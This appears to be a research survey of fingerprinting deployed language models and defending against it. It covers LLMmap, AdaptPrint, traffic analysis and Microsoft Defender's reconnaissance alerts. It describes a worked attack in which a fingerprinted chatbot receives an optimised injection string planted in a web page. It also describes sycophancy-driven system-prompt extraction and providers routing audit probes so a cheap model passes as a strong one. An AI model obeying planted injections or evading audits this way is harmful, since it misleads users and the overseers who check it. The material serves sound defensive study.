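Random guessing among 42 models would be right 2.4% of the time. The 81.2% figure is most relevant to a tool that people keep using as new models come out, because it measures accuracy on models the network wasn't trained on. To get it, the researchers trained the network 42 times, leaving out a different model each time. Accuracy for individual models ranged from about 72% to 88%.

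In the closed-set test, LLMmap was least accurate on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it identified correctly about 85% of the time. It mostly confused the model with relatives such as Smaug, which another company made by fine-tuning Llama-3-70B-Instruct (training it further on new data). This kind of mistake may matter little to an attacker, since an attack prepared on a close relative has some chance of working on the original.

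All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The proprietary ones include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which their makers have since replaced several times, so the percentages measure how easy models of that generation were to tell apart.

### How weak evidence adds up

None of the eight questions has to identify the model by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 42 models are equally likely and that each answer is three times as likely to come from the true model as from any rival. Suppose also that the answers are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help to predict the next. After n answers, the attacker's confidence in the true model is:

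P(n) = 3^n / (3^n + 41)

The 41 in the formula is the number of rival models. Each rival keeps a weight of 1, while the true model's weight triples with every answer.

| Answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 7% | 18% | 40% | 66% | 86% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

LLMmap can identify a model almost conclusively from eight answers, but with only one it does little better than guessing. If a filter blocks half the questions, the attacker can still identify the model with 66% accuracy.

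LLMmap's actual accuracy rises quickly over the first three questions, then more slowly. If its confidence matched its accuracy, reaching 90% after three questions would require each answer to favour the true model by about 7 to 1 (7.17³ ≈ 369, and 369 ÷ 410 = 90%). Reaching 95.3% after eight questions would require a combined factor of about 830. The last five answers together would therefore multiply the evidence by little more than two, whereas five independent answers at 3 to 1 would multiply it by 243.

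Accuracy levels off after eight questions partly because the most effective questions come first. The answers are also far from independent, which would help explain the plateau. Smaug probably responds much like Llama-3-70B, so if one question fails to separate the two, the next will usually fail too.

### Newer and modified models

Later research suggests that LLMmap's accuracy drops outside the conditions of its original test. *AdaptPrint* tested it on 12 mostly newer models, each under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidate models. LLMmap named the right model 36.6% of the time and ranked it in the top five 74.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 57.4% with only 12 candidates and a better reference library, made from answers under many system prompts.

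These numbers come from researchers presenting a competing method, and the lower one relies on signatures collected under a single general system prompt, which isn't how LLMmap's designers built theirs. But the test was more realistic in that ten of its system prompts came from public projects and were on average more than eight times as long as the ones it borrowed from LLMmap. Operators of real products often write long system prompts, which influence answers more than short ones do. Even 36.6% is about ten times better than guessing among 27 models, and an attacker can feasibly prepare for each model on a list of five candidates.

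Fine-tuning is another problem for LLMmap. Pasquini and colleagues compared the signature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with those of five modified versions. The closest signature came from a version whose developers had removed its safety training, which answered harmful requests but otherwise behaved much like the original. The most distant came from a version fine-tuned on medical data, whose answers now named OpenAI as its maker and whose refusals took a new form.

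*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could find the parent of a modified model. It ranked the correct parent first in 5 of 22 cases and in the top three in 11. LLMmap wasn't designed for this task, but a heavily fine-tuned model is probably still harder to fingerprint than one used as downloaded.

*CertClaim* (2026) points out that auditors may find a legitimate variant of a model looks more like some other model, because LLMmap's reference library holds each model in only one configuration. Users can average over several configurations when they add a model, which should help with different system prompts but less with fine-tuning.

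### Using the name in an attack

To show what an attacker gains from fingerprinting, Pasquini and colleagues ran a complete attack on a chat application hosted on their own machines. The application was HuggingChat, an open-source chat program that can search the web, running Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct with a randomly chosen system prompt.

The attacker in this demonstration starts without knowing which model they are talking to. They type the eight questions into the chat window and give the answers to LLMmap, which ranks the correct version first. They then download a copy of the model and use an existing optimisation program to search for a string of text that makes that model obey any instructions sent with it. The string looks like gibberish to a person.

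Finally, the attacker hides the string in a web page, along with an instruction to promote an invented cryptocurrency. When another user asks about the page's topic, the application retrieves the page and the model recommends the cryptocurrency.

This was one successful attack on one small model, and the researchers didn't compare it with a generic injection in the same application. They cite earlier work on the optimisation program for that comparison. The demonstration is more useful for showing what the operator's log would contain. The eight questions come from the attacker's account, possibly weeks before the attack. The injection arrives in a web page that an innocent user's search retrieved. The two events don't share an account or a network address, so an investigator who starts from the cryptocurrency advice has no obvious way to trace the attack back to the probing.

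An operator can still stop this attack without hiding the model, by checking retrieved pages for strange text or preventing them from influencing anything important. These defenses would also work against attackers who identified the model in some other way, such as from a job advertisement.

### An attempt to hide the model

The researchers also tested a defence, assuming the defender knew how LLMmap works. The defence checked the model's answers rather than blocking the exact questions, which an attacker could reword. It flagged any answer that contained all or part of the model's or vendor's name, or a standard refusal phrase such as "I cannot provide".

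The application then replaced each flagged answer with either a fixed reply, "I cannot answer that", or an answer to the same question from another model chosen at random from the pool. Both methods reduced LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Using a random model worked better because it gave the classifier false evidence, while the fixed reply only removed evidence.

When the researchers adapted the attack by replacing the identity questions and harmful requests with other types of question, its accuracy returned to roughly what it had been without the defence.

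Replacing every refusal with the same sentence is the most practical part of this defence. The user wasn't going to get an answer anyway, so little is lost unless the refusal contained something useful, such as a helpline number. Flagging vendor names is less practical, because an assistant that can't mention Google can't explain how to sign in with a Google account. The experiment also doesn't show how many harmless answers the rule would flag. Using a random model is the least practical part, because the operator would have to run or rent a whole pool of models, and a harmful request that the main model refused might go to one that answers it.

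### Would full prevention make the application useless?

Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders can't prevent fingerprinting by blocking more types of question, because almost any question reveals something about the model. To test this, they drew three random sets of 30 prompts from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 everyday instructions for training models. The prompts included checking whether 12 is prime and listing the benefits of social media. When retrained on each set, LLMmap needed more questions than before but still reached about 90% accuracy.

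The researchers conclude that an attacker could choose probes that look exactly like honest users' questions. A defender could not block those probes without also blocking honest users, which would make the application useless.

As an argument against blocking, this is convincing for a general chatbot but less so for a specialised product. Somebody who asks a bank's assistant about prime numbers, social media and impressionist painting in one session doesn't look like a customer, and a filter for off-topic questions would probably stop most of these questions. The attacker would have to write questions about banking, which is possible but takes more work. Later methods such as *AdaptPrint* take this approach.

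Contrary to the argument's assumption, a model can also be made harder to identify while it still answers. In *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) had a second model reword the answers. They began with nine small open models, each of which LLMmap had identified correctly in at least 18 of 20 attempts. Rewording reduced accuracy to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model. The best of seven sets of rewording instructions reduced average accuracy to 24%.

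The rewritten answers kept most of their meaning, with an average cosine similarity to the originals of about 0.96. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the score may hardly change when a refund period goes from 14 days to 30. One of the seven sets of instructions called for the second model to replace identifying details with plausible but misleading ones, which is risky in a product that gives people facts. Running a second model on every answer also adds cost and delay.

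Kurian and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the test many times might still reveal a pattern, because the true model may come up more often than any other. The classifier in their experiment was also trained on answers that had not been reworded. An attacker who suspected the defence could train on reworded answers, which would probably restore some of the lost accuracy.

LLMmap is probably right that a chatbot can't both write freely and hide its model completely. But an operator may be satisfied with making identification slower and less certain, and rewording seems to achieve that, though with a trade-off. An attacker who is right a quarter of the time has to prepare for several models or risk wasting effort on the wrong one.

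How much an attacker can learn about the model also depends on what the application returns. An email sorter that puts each message in one of five folders reveals at most 2.3 bits of information per message (log₂ 5), while telling 42 equally likely models apart takes 5.4 bits (log₂ 42). Three messages could be enough in theory, but an attacker would need many more in practice because most models would choose the same folder for most messages. Returning only the folder would not make the sorter less useful.

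## Identifying a model from ordinary questions or encrypted traffic

LLMmap's fixed questions are off topic for most products, so a filter can catch them. *AdaptPrint*, a paper from August 2026, instead generates questions on the application's subject and looks for the known model whose answers most resemble the application's. Other researchers have identified models from the size and timing of encrypted network traffic, without sending any questions.

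### Questions a customer might ask

AdaptPrint has a separate language model write its questions. For a shopping assistant, that model wrote a question comparing two espresso machines for a couple with different tastes in coffee and little counter space. For a pet-care assistant, it wrote a question from an owner asking whether a cat that has started urinating on the bathmat needs an emergency vet or is only stressed by the owner's new job.

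Like LLMmap's questions, ordinary questions have to draw different answers from different models and consistent answers from each one. A dilemma with several constraints suits this purpose because each model tends to weigh the constraints in its own way.

AdaptPrint then compares the application with a pool of candidate models in three ways:

- Direct probing gives each candidate the same question and compares the answers.
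- Continuation probing gives each candidate the first part of the application's answer to continue, then compares the result with the rest of the real answer. AdaptPrint does this from three different points in the text.
- Follow-up probing sends the application another question about its answer, gives the candidates the same exchange, and compares the replies.

Continuation and follow-up probing are meant to reduce the influence of the system prompt. The candidate models receive text that the application wrote under its own system prompt, so they adopt some of that text's tone and format. In a small test with four open models, each model generally assigned the highest probability to its own answers.

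Half of each comparison measures similarity of meaning, using embeddings as LLMmap does. The other half measures how many short runs of words two answers share:

J(x, y) = |G(x) ∩ G(y)| / |G(x) ∪ G(y)|

Here G(x) is the set of word runs in answer x. For example, "take the cat to the vet" and "take the cat to a vet" contain seven different two-word runs between them and share three, so J is 3/7, or 0.43. A candidate's final score is:

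score = 0.25 × (D + C1 + C2 + F)

D is the result of direct probing, C1 and C2 are the best two of the three continuations, and F is the follow-up. AdaptPrint returns the candidate with the highest score.

The attacker queries the candidate models outside the application and sends the application only two messages per starting question. A full run with three starting questions therefore leaves six ordinary-looking messages in the operator's log. The researchers report an average cost of about 4.4 cents per run.

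### Accuracy and the limits of content filters

AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 80.6% of 216 tests, which used the same 12 models, 18 system prompts and 27 candidates on which LLMmap did poorly. The right model was in the top three in 90.3% of the tests and in the top five in 92.1%. The best competing method, ZeroPrint, which relies on code-completion questions, ranked the right model first in 48.1%.

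| Method | 27 candidates; rivals' reference answers from one system prompt | 12 candidates; rivals' reference answers from many system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| AdaptPrint, one question | 56.0–65.7% | 72.2–78.7% |
| AdaptPrint, two questions | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| AdaptPrint, three questions | 80.6% | 87.0% |

Much of AdaptPrint's lead comes from the competing methods' limited reference libraries. When those methods had better libraries and every method had fewer candidates, AdaptPrint's lead over ZeroPrint fell to 8.8 points, and AdaptPrint with one question did about as well as ZeroPrint. The greater advantage for an attacker is that AdaptPrint doesn't need such a library and its questions resemble those customers ask.

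Filters for prompt injection, jailbreaks and off-topic questions let nearly all of AdaptPrint's questions through, because the questions contain no instruction to ignore earlier text, no harmful request and no mention of the model. A list of known questions won't help either, because AdaptPrint generates new ones for each application. An output safety filter flagged about 1% of the answers, mostly because they concerned medicine or fitness, and an operator who investigated those alerts would find what looks like a genuine health question.

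Someone who asks three detailed questions and follows up on each answer looks like an unusually engaged customer. An operator could search for long questions with several constraints, but people who explain their problems carefully write those too. The paper doesn't compare AdaptPrint's traffic with real customers' messages, so it gives no false positive rate for such a search.

AdaptPrint usually misidentified one model from Xiaomi, because its answers were so long that they shared too few runs of words with other texts. It did better with two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranking the parent model first in 8 of 12 tests. The only test on a public product used a Python chatbot on Poe, a site that hosts chatbots. The chatbot's maker had disclosed that it ran GPT-4o mini, and AdaptPrint identified the model correctly after two messages.

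The model may not be in the attacker's candidate pool, so AdaptPrint does not name a model if the top two scores are too close. Requiring a larger gap rejects more unknown models but also discards more correct identifications.

### Fewer questions, or none of the attacker's own

Automated selection can reduce the number of questions further. Kurian and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to choose questions for LLMmap from a pool of 50. The pool included requests for an opinion on universal basic income and for a Python function that solves quadratic equations. The three selected questions identified nine small open models correctly in 169 of 180 attempts (93.9%).

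Three random questions from the same pool still produced 148 correct identifications (82.2%), which suggests these nine models were fairly easy to tell apart. The researchers varied the sampling settings but not the system prompt, so the 93.9% is not comparable with AdaptPrint's 80.6%.

An attacker may not need to choose the questions at all. Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, trained a classifier on the answers of 14 models to 5,000 everyday prompts. They then tested it on 1,000 simulated applications:

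| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier, one ordinary answer | 70.8% |
| Classifier, ten ordinary answers | 79.4% |
| LLMmap, same applications | 74.4% |
| Classifier and LLMmap combined | 86.5% |
| Repeated attempts to make the model name itself | 31.6% |

The combined method takes a weighted average of the probabilities from the classifier and LLMmap, which helps because the two make different mistakes. The classifier alone is harder to defend against because an attacker could apply it to text that an application has already published, such as an assistant's public replies to product reviews, without leaving any probes in the operator's log.

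Bhardwaj and Mishra note that many real applications use several models. One may answer simple questions while another handles difficult ones, or one may edit another's output. *AdaptPrint* also warns that switching between models makes fingerprinting less reliable, although its paired questions will often reach the same model because they share a topic. Many operators already switch models to save money, and this may also give them some protection against fingerprinting, though neither paper measured how much.

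### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its size or timing. Many chat applications stream their answers, sending text as the model produces it. When a server sends each piece of text as a separate message, a longer piece makes a larger packet (the unit in which networks carry data), and a slower model leaves longer gaps between packets. Someone who can observe the connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi network, can record the packet sizes and timing without decrypting anything.

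Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues sent 60 prompts, 100 times each, to each of ten open models on their own server (*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, September 2026). They kept only the time, size and direction of every packet in these 60,000 exchanges. A classifier trained on this data identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

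To find out which features mattered, the researchers took one recording of each prompt for each model and trained the classifier on different groups of features. With all 168 features, its accuracy was 95.7%.

| Features | Accuracy with only these | Accuracy without these |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Packet order | 48.0% | 95.8% |
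| Transmission rate | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

A burst is an unbroken run of packets travelling in one direction. Burst features describe each run's size in bytes, its duration and the gaps between runs, so they combine information about size and timing. This explains why the classifier stayed accurate without the separate size or timing features. Total volume was much less useful because it depends heavily on the prompt.

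The researchers also estimated that burst sizes alone provide 3.02 of the 3.32 bits of information (log₂ 10) needed to identify one of ten equally likely models.

Some of this information seems to come from the server software. The smallest burst in a response hardly varied for any given model, but it had eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues think this may reflect fixed records that the server sends with each answer. Another possibility, which they didn't test, is that the server repeats the model's name in every message, as many do, so a longer name makes a larger packet. They describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole deployed system, not only of the model. An attacker would therefore need reference recordings from a similar system, since those from a different server might be of little use.

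The researchers then changed the conditions:

- Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.
- Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, reduced it to 75.0% at a temperature of 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5.
- Increasing the number of candidate models from 5 to 20 reduced it from 98.5% to 92.2%.

The "rewording" added instructions before and after the original prompt, using a technique from LLMmap, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary paraphrase would help. The classifier was also trained on traffic under the original settings. An observer who expected such changes could train on them too, so the 69.5% probably makes the protection look stronger than it would be against that observer.

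The result for 20 models is more worrying, because the accuracy of a simpler classifier with 35 features fell from 76.0% to 48.8% in the same test. However, the right model was always among the candidates. The researchers also recorded the traffic as early as they could, before delays on a long internet route could blur the timing much. Accuracy on real connections may well be lower.

An outside observer has to be on the network path, and most people who might attack a chatbot are not. But a user of the application also receives these packets and could measure them while asking any question. The operator's log would contain nothing suspicious in either case, so the operator can't rely on it for detection and has to change what the traffic reveals.

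Users also have a reason to want this changed, because the traffic from a model's answers can reveal what type of request they sent. With the model held constant, the request type was correctly identified from six possibilities 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

### Ways to hide the model

Having a second model rewrite every answer has the best-measured effect on LLMmap, but its size depends heavily on the rewriting instructions. Of the seven sets Kurian and colleagues tested, the best cut LLMmap's accuracy to 24% and the worst left it at 47%. With the best set, LLMmap named the rewriting model 17% of the time. The researchers picked a different rewriter at random for each test, and an operator who always used the same one might replace one recognisable fingerprint with another.

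Rewriting also loses the original wording, which matters if an answer contains code or a quotation. The researchers don't report how long rewriting takes, but if the rewriter needs the complete answer, the application can't stream it and the user has to wait for both models. They also tried using a third model to judge the rewritten text, but this took significantly longer and added little.

AdaptPrint reports tests against filters but not against rewriting. LLMmap depends heavily on AI vendor names and refusals, which a rewriter can replace. An answer to an AdaptPrint question about espresso machines contains neither, and the rewriter is supposed to preserve the answer's recommendation. Rewriting would therefore probably protect less against AdaptPrint than against LLMmap.

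Another option is to train a model to imitate a different one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, June 2026) studies this as a form of fraud in which a provider charges for a strong model but serves a cheap one. Its method, GhostPrint, uses inexpensive fine-tuning to make the cheap model answer fingerprinting questions as the strong one would.

When both models came from the same family, LLMmap misidentified the imitation as the strong model in 76% to 95% of tests, compared with 4% to 12% before the fine-tuning. When the models came from different families, the rate was 0% in one test and 6% in the other. Scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed, though one small model's mathematics score fell from 10.7% to 8.7%.

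The researchers explain the weakness of fingerprinting with a mathematical bound. They prove that a small correction can't make a weaker model's weights match a stronger model's for every possible input. Matching them on a narrow set of questions is much easier. With the best correction AB, the average error satisfies:

E |(W − W' − AB)x|² ≤ |R|² (λ_(r+1) + ... + λ_d)

W and W' are corresponding weight matrices in the strong and weak models, R is the difference between them, and x is the internal representation of a question. The number r limits how complex the correction can be. The λ values, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much the questions vary in each direction. If all the questions are similar, only the first few values are large and the rest sum to nearly zero, so a simple correction is enough. The bound covers a single matrix, so it gives a reason why imitation can work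 but doesn't prove that a whole model can be imitated.

An honest operator could in principle use the same method to mislead attackers, but the study didn't test this. The operator would need access to the model's weights, which rules out most proprietary models. Like the answer-swapping defence Pasquini and colleagues tried, imitation depends on knowing what the attacker will ask. The operator can train on LLMmap's published questions but not on questions AdaptPrint hasn't generated yet. Even if the model successfully imitated another in its family, the attacker would identify a close relative of the real model.

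An operator can try to hinder traffic analysis by adding meaningless bytes to make packets the same size (padding) or by sending several pieces of text together (batching). Pouryousef and colleagues discuss both but don't measure how well they hide the model. In their tests, timing features alone identified the model 66.5% of the time, so even perfect padding would probably leave an observer with much of the identifying information.

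A separate experiment on groups of cooperating AI agents supports this estimate. A classifier used the agents' traffic to identify which of ten kinds of task they were working on. Removing all information about size reduced its accuracy from about 86% to between 54% and 59%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. Padding text uses little extra bandwidth, however, because text takes up much less than images or video.

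Batching affects both size and timing, but it makes users wait. The typical gap between packets ranged from 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model, so holding back a 300-piece answer until it was complete would make the user wait roughly 6 to 16 seconds for any text. An observer would then see mainly the total size and the length of the wait, and total size alone identified the model only 23% of the time. Sending 20 pieces at a time would delay the first text by about a second at most but leave more of the pattern visible.

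### Customers and auditors need fingerprinting too

Model makers can use fingerprinting to look for services that violate a licence. A company that pays for an expensive model can use it to check that the provider isn't serving a cheaper one. Any method that hides a model's identity from attackers can therefore also hide a substitution from paying customers.

Zhang and colleagues tested probe detection by training a small classifier to recognise LLMmap's questions, then sending only those questions to the strong model and everything else to the weak one. This passed the audit 35% of the time for one model family and 70% for two others. An operator who wants to catch attackers would build much the same classifier. Auditors and attackers therefore both have good reason to use questions that resemble ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't recognise them and treat them differently.

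Fingerprinting can also lead customers to accuse honest providers. In the same study, LLMmap recognised the genuine strong models 81% to 92% of the time, so a customer who relied on one test would wrongly suspect an honest provider in 8% to 19% of cases. Repeating the test would help if the errors were random, but it would help less if the provider's system prompt caused them.

Testing ability as well as style would make imitation harder. GhostPrint made a small Gemma model look like a larger one to LLMmap, but the small model scored 8.7% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 49.6% for the larger one. A customer who tried 50 of the problems would see about 4 correct answers instead of 25. Another pair of models scored 78.0% and 85.5%, so the customer would need several hundred problems to tell them apart reliably.

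Model owners who look for stolen copies have a similar problem. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that a dishonest host could evade ten published ownership checks, most of them almost completely.

Regulators may need to know more than the model's name, because the same model can behave safely under one configuration and harmfully under another. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for checking whether a deployed configuration matches one that a regulator has already evaluated. The method prompts the model for a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Models are poor at producing random sequences, and their biases change with the temperature, the system prompt and any modification of the weights.

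From 32 such requests, FLIPS identified the right configuration out of 237 with 77% accuracy, while an adapted version of LLMmap reached at most 33%. FLIPS was much worse at detecting configurations it hadn't seen before. When these made up 10% of the total, it caught 41% of them, and only 23% of the configurations it flagged as new were new. The method also assumes that the provider is honest. A bank could easily recognise 32 requests to its chatbot for random strings of "car" and "sun" as an audit, and the chatbot's off-topic filter would probably reject them.

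An operator can avoid part of this conflict by telling customers which model the application uses, as the maker of the Python chatbot on Poe did. Customers would still need a way to verify the claim, and attackers would learn the model's name too. But if six ordinary messages can usually reveal the model, the operator gives up little by disclosing it.

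## Microsoft's alert for reconnaissance against AI applications

Companies that rent a model from a cloud provider can often buy detection from the same provider. Microsoft Defender for Cloud monitors customers' cloud resources for signs of attack, and one of its paid plans raises alerts about language models hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* listed an alert named "LLM Reconnaissance Attempt Detected" (LLM stands for large language model).

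Early warning is useful because the attack that follows can be hard to detect. Microsoft (2026) points out that someone who influences an AI agent's planning may get it to misbehave using only permissions it already has, which traditional security controls struggle to catch.

### The full set of alerts

The February list had 17 alerts for AI applications and 12 for AI agents, programs in which a model plans several steps and calls tools itself. All 12 agent alerts were in preview, meaning customers could use them but Microsoft hadn't declared them finished. The table groups the 29 alerts by subject and gives Microsoft's severity rating for each.

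| Subject of the alert | Applications | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts, blocked or only detected | Medium | Medium |
| Phishing links in prompts, answers or tool results | High | High |
| Instructions in invisible characters | High | High |
| Access from Tor or a known malicious address | High | High |
| Suspicious user agent (the name a client program gives for itself) | Medium | Medium |
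| Unusual volume of requests | Medium | Medium |
| Many identical requests | Medium | None |
| Change in who or what accesses the model | Medium | None |
| Passwords or keys in an answer | Medium | None |
| High-risk administrative operation | Medium | None |
| Sensitive data that the application doesn't normally discuss | Medium (preview) | None |
| Unexpected use of a tool | Low | None |
| Reconnaissance | Low (preview) | Low |
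| Attempt to extract an agent's instructions | None | Low |

The reconnaissance alert covers attempts to extract system instructions, learn what the model can do or get past its guardrails. Microsoft says such prompts may come before a prompt injection or jailbreak. The jailbreak alerts, which have a higher severity, also cover attempts to get past guardrails. Microsoft doesn't explain how it separates the two kinds of alert, so a single message might raise both.

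The name of the last alert in the table, "AI agent instruction prompt leak detected", is misleading. Microsoft describes an attempt to extract the agent's instructions, not a confirmed leak. An analyst still has to read the agent's answer to find out whether it revealed any of them.

Some of the other alerts could catch reconnaissance too. A scanner that sends the same stock question thousands of times, like the one in GreyNoise's honeypot logs, might trigger the alert for identical requests, which Microsoft designed to detect attempts to run up a customer's bill. Microsoft also labels the alerts for suspicious user agents and changed access patterns as "Reconnaissance".

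Severity ratings are partly subjective. Microsoft lists the alert for invisible instructions as High, but *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts*, by a Microsoft employee who posts as anas_hadidi (2025), lists it as Medium.

### What changed in July 2026

The reconnaissance alert doesn't appear in that walk-through of 3 December 2025, so Microsoft probably added it during the following two months. The agent alerts arrived in February 2026, when *Extending Defender’s AI Threat Protection to Microsoft Foundry Agents* (danielavillarreal, 2026) announced a free preview for agents built with Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developing AI products.

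The free agent alerts ended after five months, when Microsoft moved security for these agents to Agent 365, a separately licensed service for managing them, on 1 July 2026. Microsoft deprecated the agent alerts in the old plan and promised equivalents that work from Agent 365's own logs. Customers without a suitable licence lost the protection. Wes Miller, an analyst at the independent firm Directions on Microsoft, noted the higher cost in *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365* (2026). Microsoft's announcement doesn't list the replacements individually, so a customer who depended on the agent reconnaissance alert should check that its equivalent exists and reaches the right people.

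The old plan still covers models, including OpenAI models hosted on Azure, and the application version of the reconnaissance alert is part of that coverage. As of June 2026, Microsoft's log of alert changes had no entry for this alert's final release or removal, although it did list the removal of the sensitive-data alert in May. The alert is most likely still in preview, but the missing entry is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because the log had no entry for the alert's introduction either.

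### What Microsoft discloses about the method

Microsoft describes the inputs to its AI alerts in general terms. According to anas_hadidi, Defender combines Microsoft's threat intelligence (its records of malicious addresses and software) with Prompt Shields, a guardrail that looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Microsoft's *AI threat protection* stated in 2025 that alerts triggered by prompts rely on Azure OpenAI's content filtering. A customer who turns off that filtering therefore can't count on those alerts. Microsoft also said that year that Defender scanned text but not images or audio, which left a gap in applications that accept them.

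Microsoft's documentation doesn't explain how Defender decides that a prompt "resembles" reconnaissance, or whether the alert considers one message or a whole conversation. It also gives no detection rate, false positive rate or precision. In *Defender for AI services* (2025), Nathan Swift of Microsoft calls the plan's alerts "high-fidelity" but gives no figures.

Customers can measure some of this themselves. Swift describes a notebook (a file of ready-made code) that safely simulates attacks to confirm that alerts arrive. In November 2025 it could trigger the alerts for jailbreaks, phishing links and suspicious user agents, but not the one for reconnaissance. For a related product that protects agents on employees' computers, Microsoft advises customers to start by only recording detections, and to check whether they are real threats before blocking anything. An operator could treat the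 reconnaissance alert similarly by sending a few dozen known probes from a test account, counting the alerts, and then investigating a month of alerts from real users.

The security practitioner's blog jeffreyappel.nl shows that an alert includes the segment of the prompt that Defender flagged but not the full prompt history, so the investigation may be slow. "What are you not allowed to discuss?" could come from a worried parent or from someone mapping the guardrails. The messages before and after it would often show which, but the operator needs its own log to see them.

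### From a single prompt to a whole session

The simplest detector Microsoft could be using is a classifier trained on examples of probing and ordinary use. It scores each prompt separately and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. It is fast enough to run on every message and works well on blunt requests for the system prompt. It does poorly on questions such as "What can you help me with?", which curious customers and attackers both ask.

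A detector that scores the whole session can use evidence too weak to justify an alert by itself. For each message, it estimates how much more common that message is in probing sessions than in ordinary ones:

r = P(message | probing) / P(message | ordinary use)

It then multiplies the ratios by the odds that a session was a probe before anyone typed anything:

odds after three messages = starting odds × r1 × r2 × r3

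Suppose one session in 20,000 is a probe. A user asks what the assistant can do (r = 2), then which subjects it must avoid (r = 50), then for the exact wording of its instructions (r = 200). These invented ratios multiply to 20,000, which brings the odds of a probe to about even. A classifier that used only the last request would put the probability at about 1%.

The messages, like the answers to LLMmap's questions, aren't fully independent evidence, so a practical system would learn their combined effect from whole conversations.

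Research on extraction supports looking beyond single messages. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested ten models in four subject areas. A single request for hidden text from the prompt succeeded 17.7% of the time on average. When the researchers followed it with a message that challenged the model's first answer and repeated the request, success rose to 86.2%. They attribute the increase to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user who disagrees with it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages probably don't describe current ones, but it still makes sense for a detector to measure persistence. An account that asks for the instructions, is refused and tries four more wordings is much more suspicious than one that asks once.

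The operator also has to decide what counts as a session. If a session is one conversation, an attacker can reset the score by opening a new chat. If it is everything an account does in a month, a heavy user will eventually ask enough odd questions to look like an attacker, unless ordinary messages lower the score. Neither choice helps much against fingerprinting with ordinary questions, because the ratio for each question stays close to 1.

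### Looking for the system prompt in the answer

An output guardrail can compare each answer with the system prompt, which no attacker can see in advance, and flag any long stretch of shared text. This detects successful extraction rather than attempts, and it works however the attacker phrased the request.

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2024) found that simple written requests often revealed the system prompt across 11 models and three collections of prompts. They also tested a strict defence that withheld any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. It stopped word-for-word copying but not answers that conveyed the prompt in an altered form.

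Matching on a run of only five words can also cause false alarms. If a shop's system prompt includes "returns are free within 30 days", a chatbot that correctly answers a question about returns will repeat it, and the filter will withhold the answer. An operator can reduce these false alarms by comparing answers only with the confidential parts of the prompt, or by requiring a longer run, although a longer run makes partial leaks easier to miss.

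A model asked for its instructions sometimes invents them, so an attacker has to work out whether the text is real. The researchers in the same study checked this by comparing the responses to several different requests, because the wording tends to vary more when the model has invented the prompt. This gives an attacker a reason to ask repeatedly, which leaves more evidence in the log.

*Safeguarding System Prompts for LLMs* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) proposes a statistical test for catching subtler leaks. The test measures how much more likely an answer is when the model has the system prompt than when it doesn't. If the prompt makes the exact wording far more likely, the answer probably contains information from the prompt, even without a long copied passage. When the test detects a leak, the application generates a new answer using a dummy prompt. The researchers preferred this to a refusal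 because an attacker could learn from a refusal that the previous guess was close. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides, and extra computation for each answer.

### Marker strings

A marker string is a random sequence of characters that the operator puts in the system prompt and then searches for in every answer. Security teams use fake passwords and documents, called canaries, in the same way. A marker has no legitimate reason to appear in an answer, so a match is very strong evidence that the system prompt has leaked.

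A long enough marker is almost impossible to match by chance. One with 16 hexadecimal characters has 16¹⁶ possible values, or about 18 billion billion. Harmless matches will mostly come from the operator's own staff testing the application or displaying the prompt while debugging.

The search takes almost no compute, needs no training data and doesn't depend on the user's language. An operator who gives each application and each version of its prompt a different marker can tell which one leaked and roughly when. The operator can also search for the marker on websites where people publish system prompts.

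Markers can miss leaks. A marker at the end of the prompt won't appear if the model reveals only the beginning, and a model that summarises its instructions will probably leave out a meaningless string. Placing several markers at different points catches more partial leaks but still misses summaries. So an answer without a marker doesn't prove that the prompt hasn't leaked. Markers also don't help detect people who only explore what the application can do, because the answers they get need not contain any of the prompt.

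### Joining the prompt with the account behind it

The details logged with a prompt can help an analyst interpret an ambiguous question. Swift describes alerts that include the user's identifier, network address and application name, so an analyst can check what else the same person has done. Sentinel, Microsoft's system for collecting and searching security logs, can combine these details with other anomalies. Microsoft lists unusual token use, unexpected locations and "impossible travel", in which one account signs in from two places too far apart for a person to have travelled between them in the time between sign-ins. In another post about hunting for AI threats, Microsoft argues that "correlation is what matters", more than new kinds of data.

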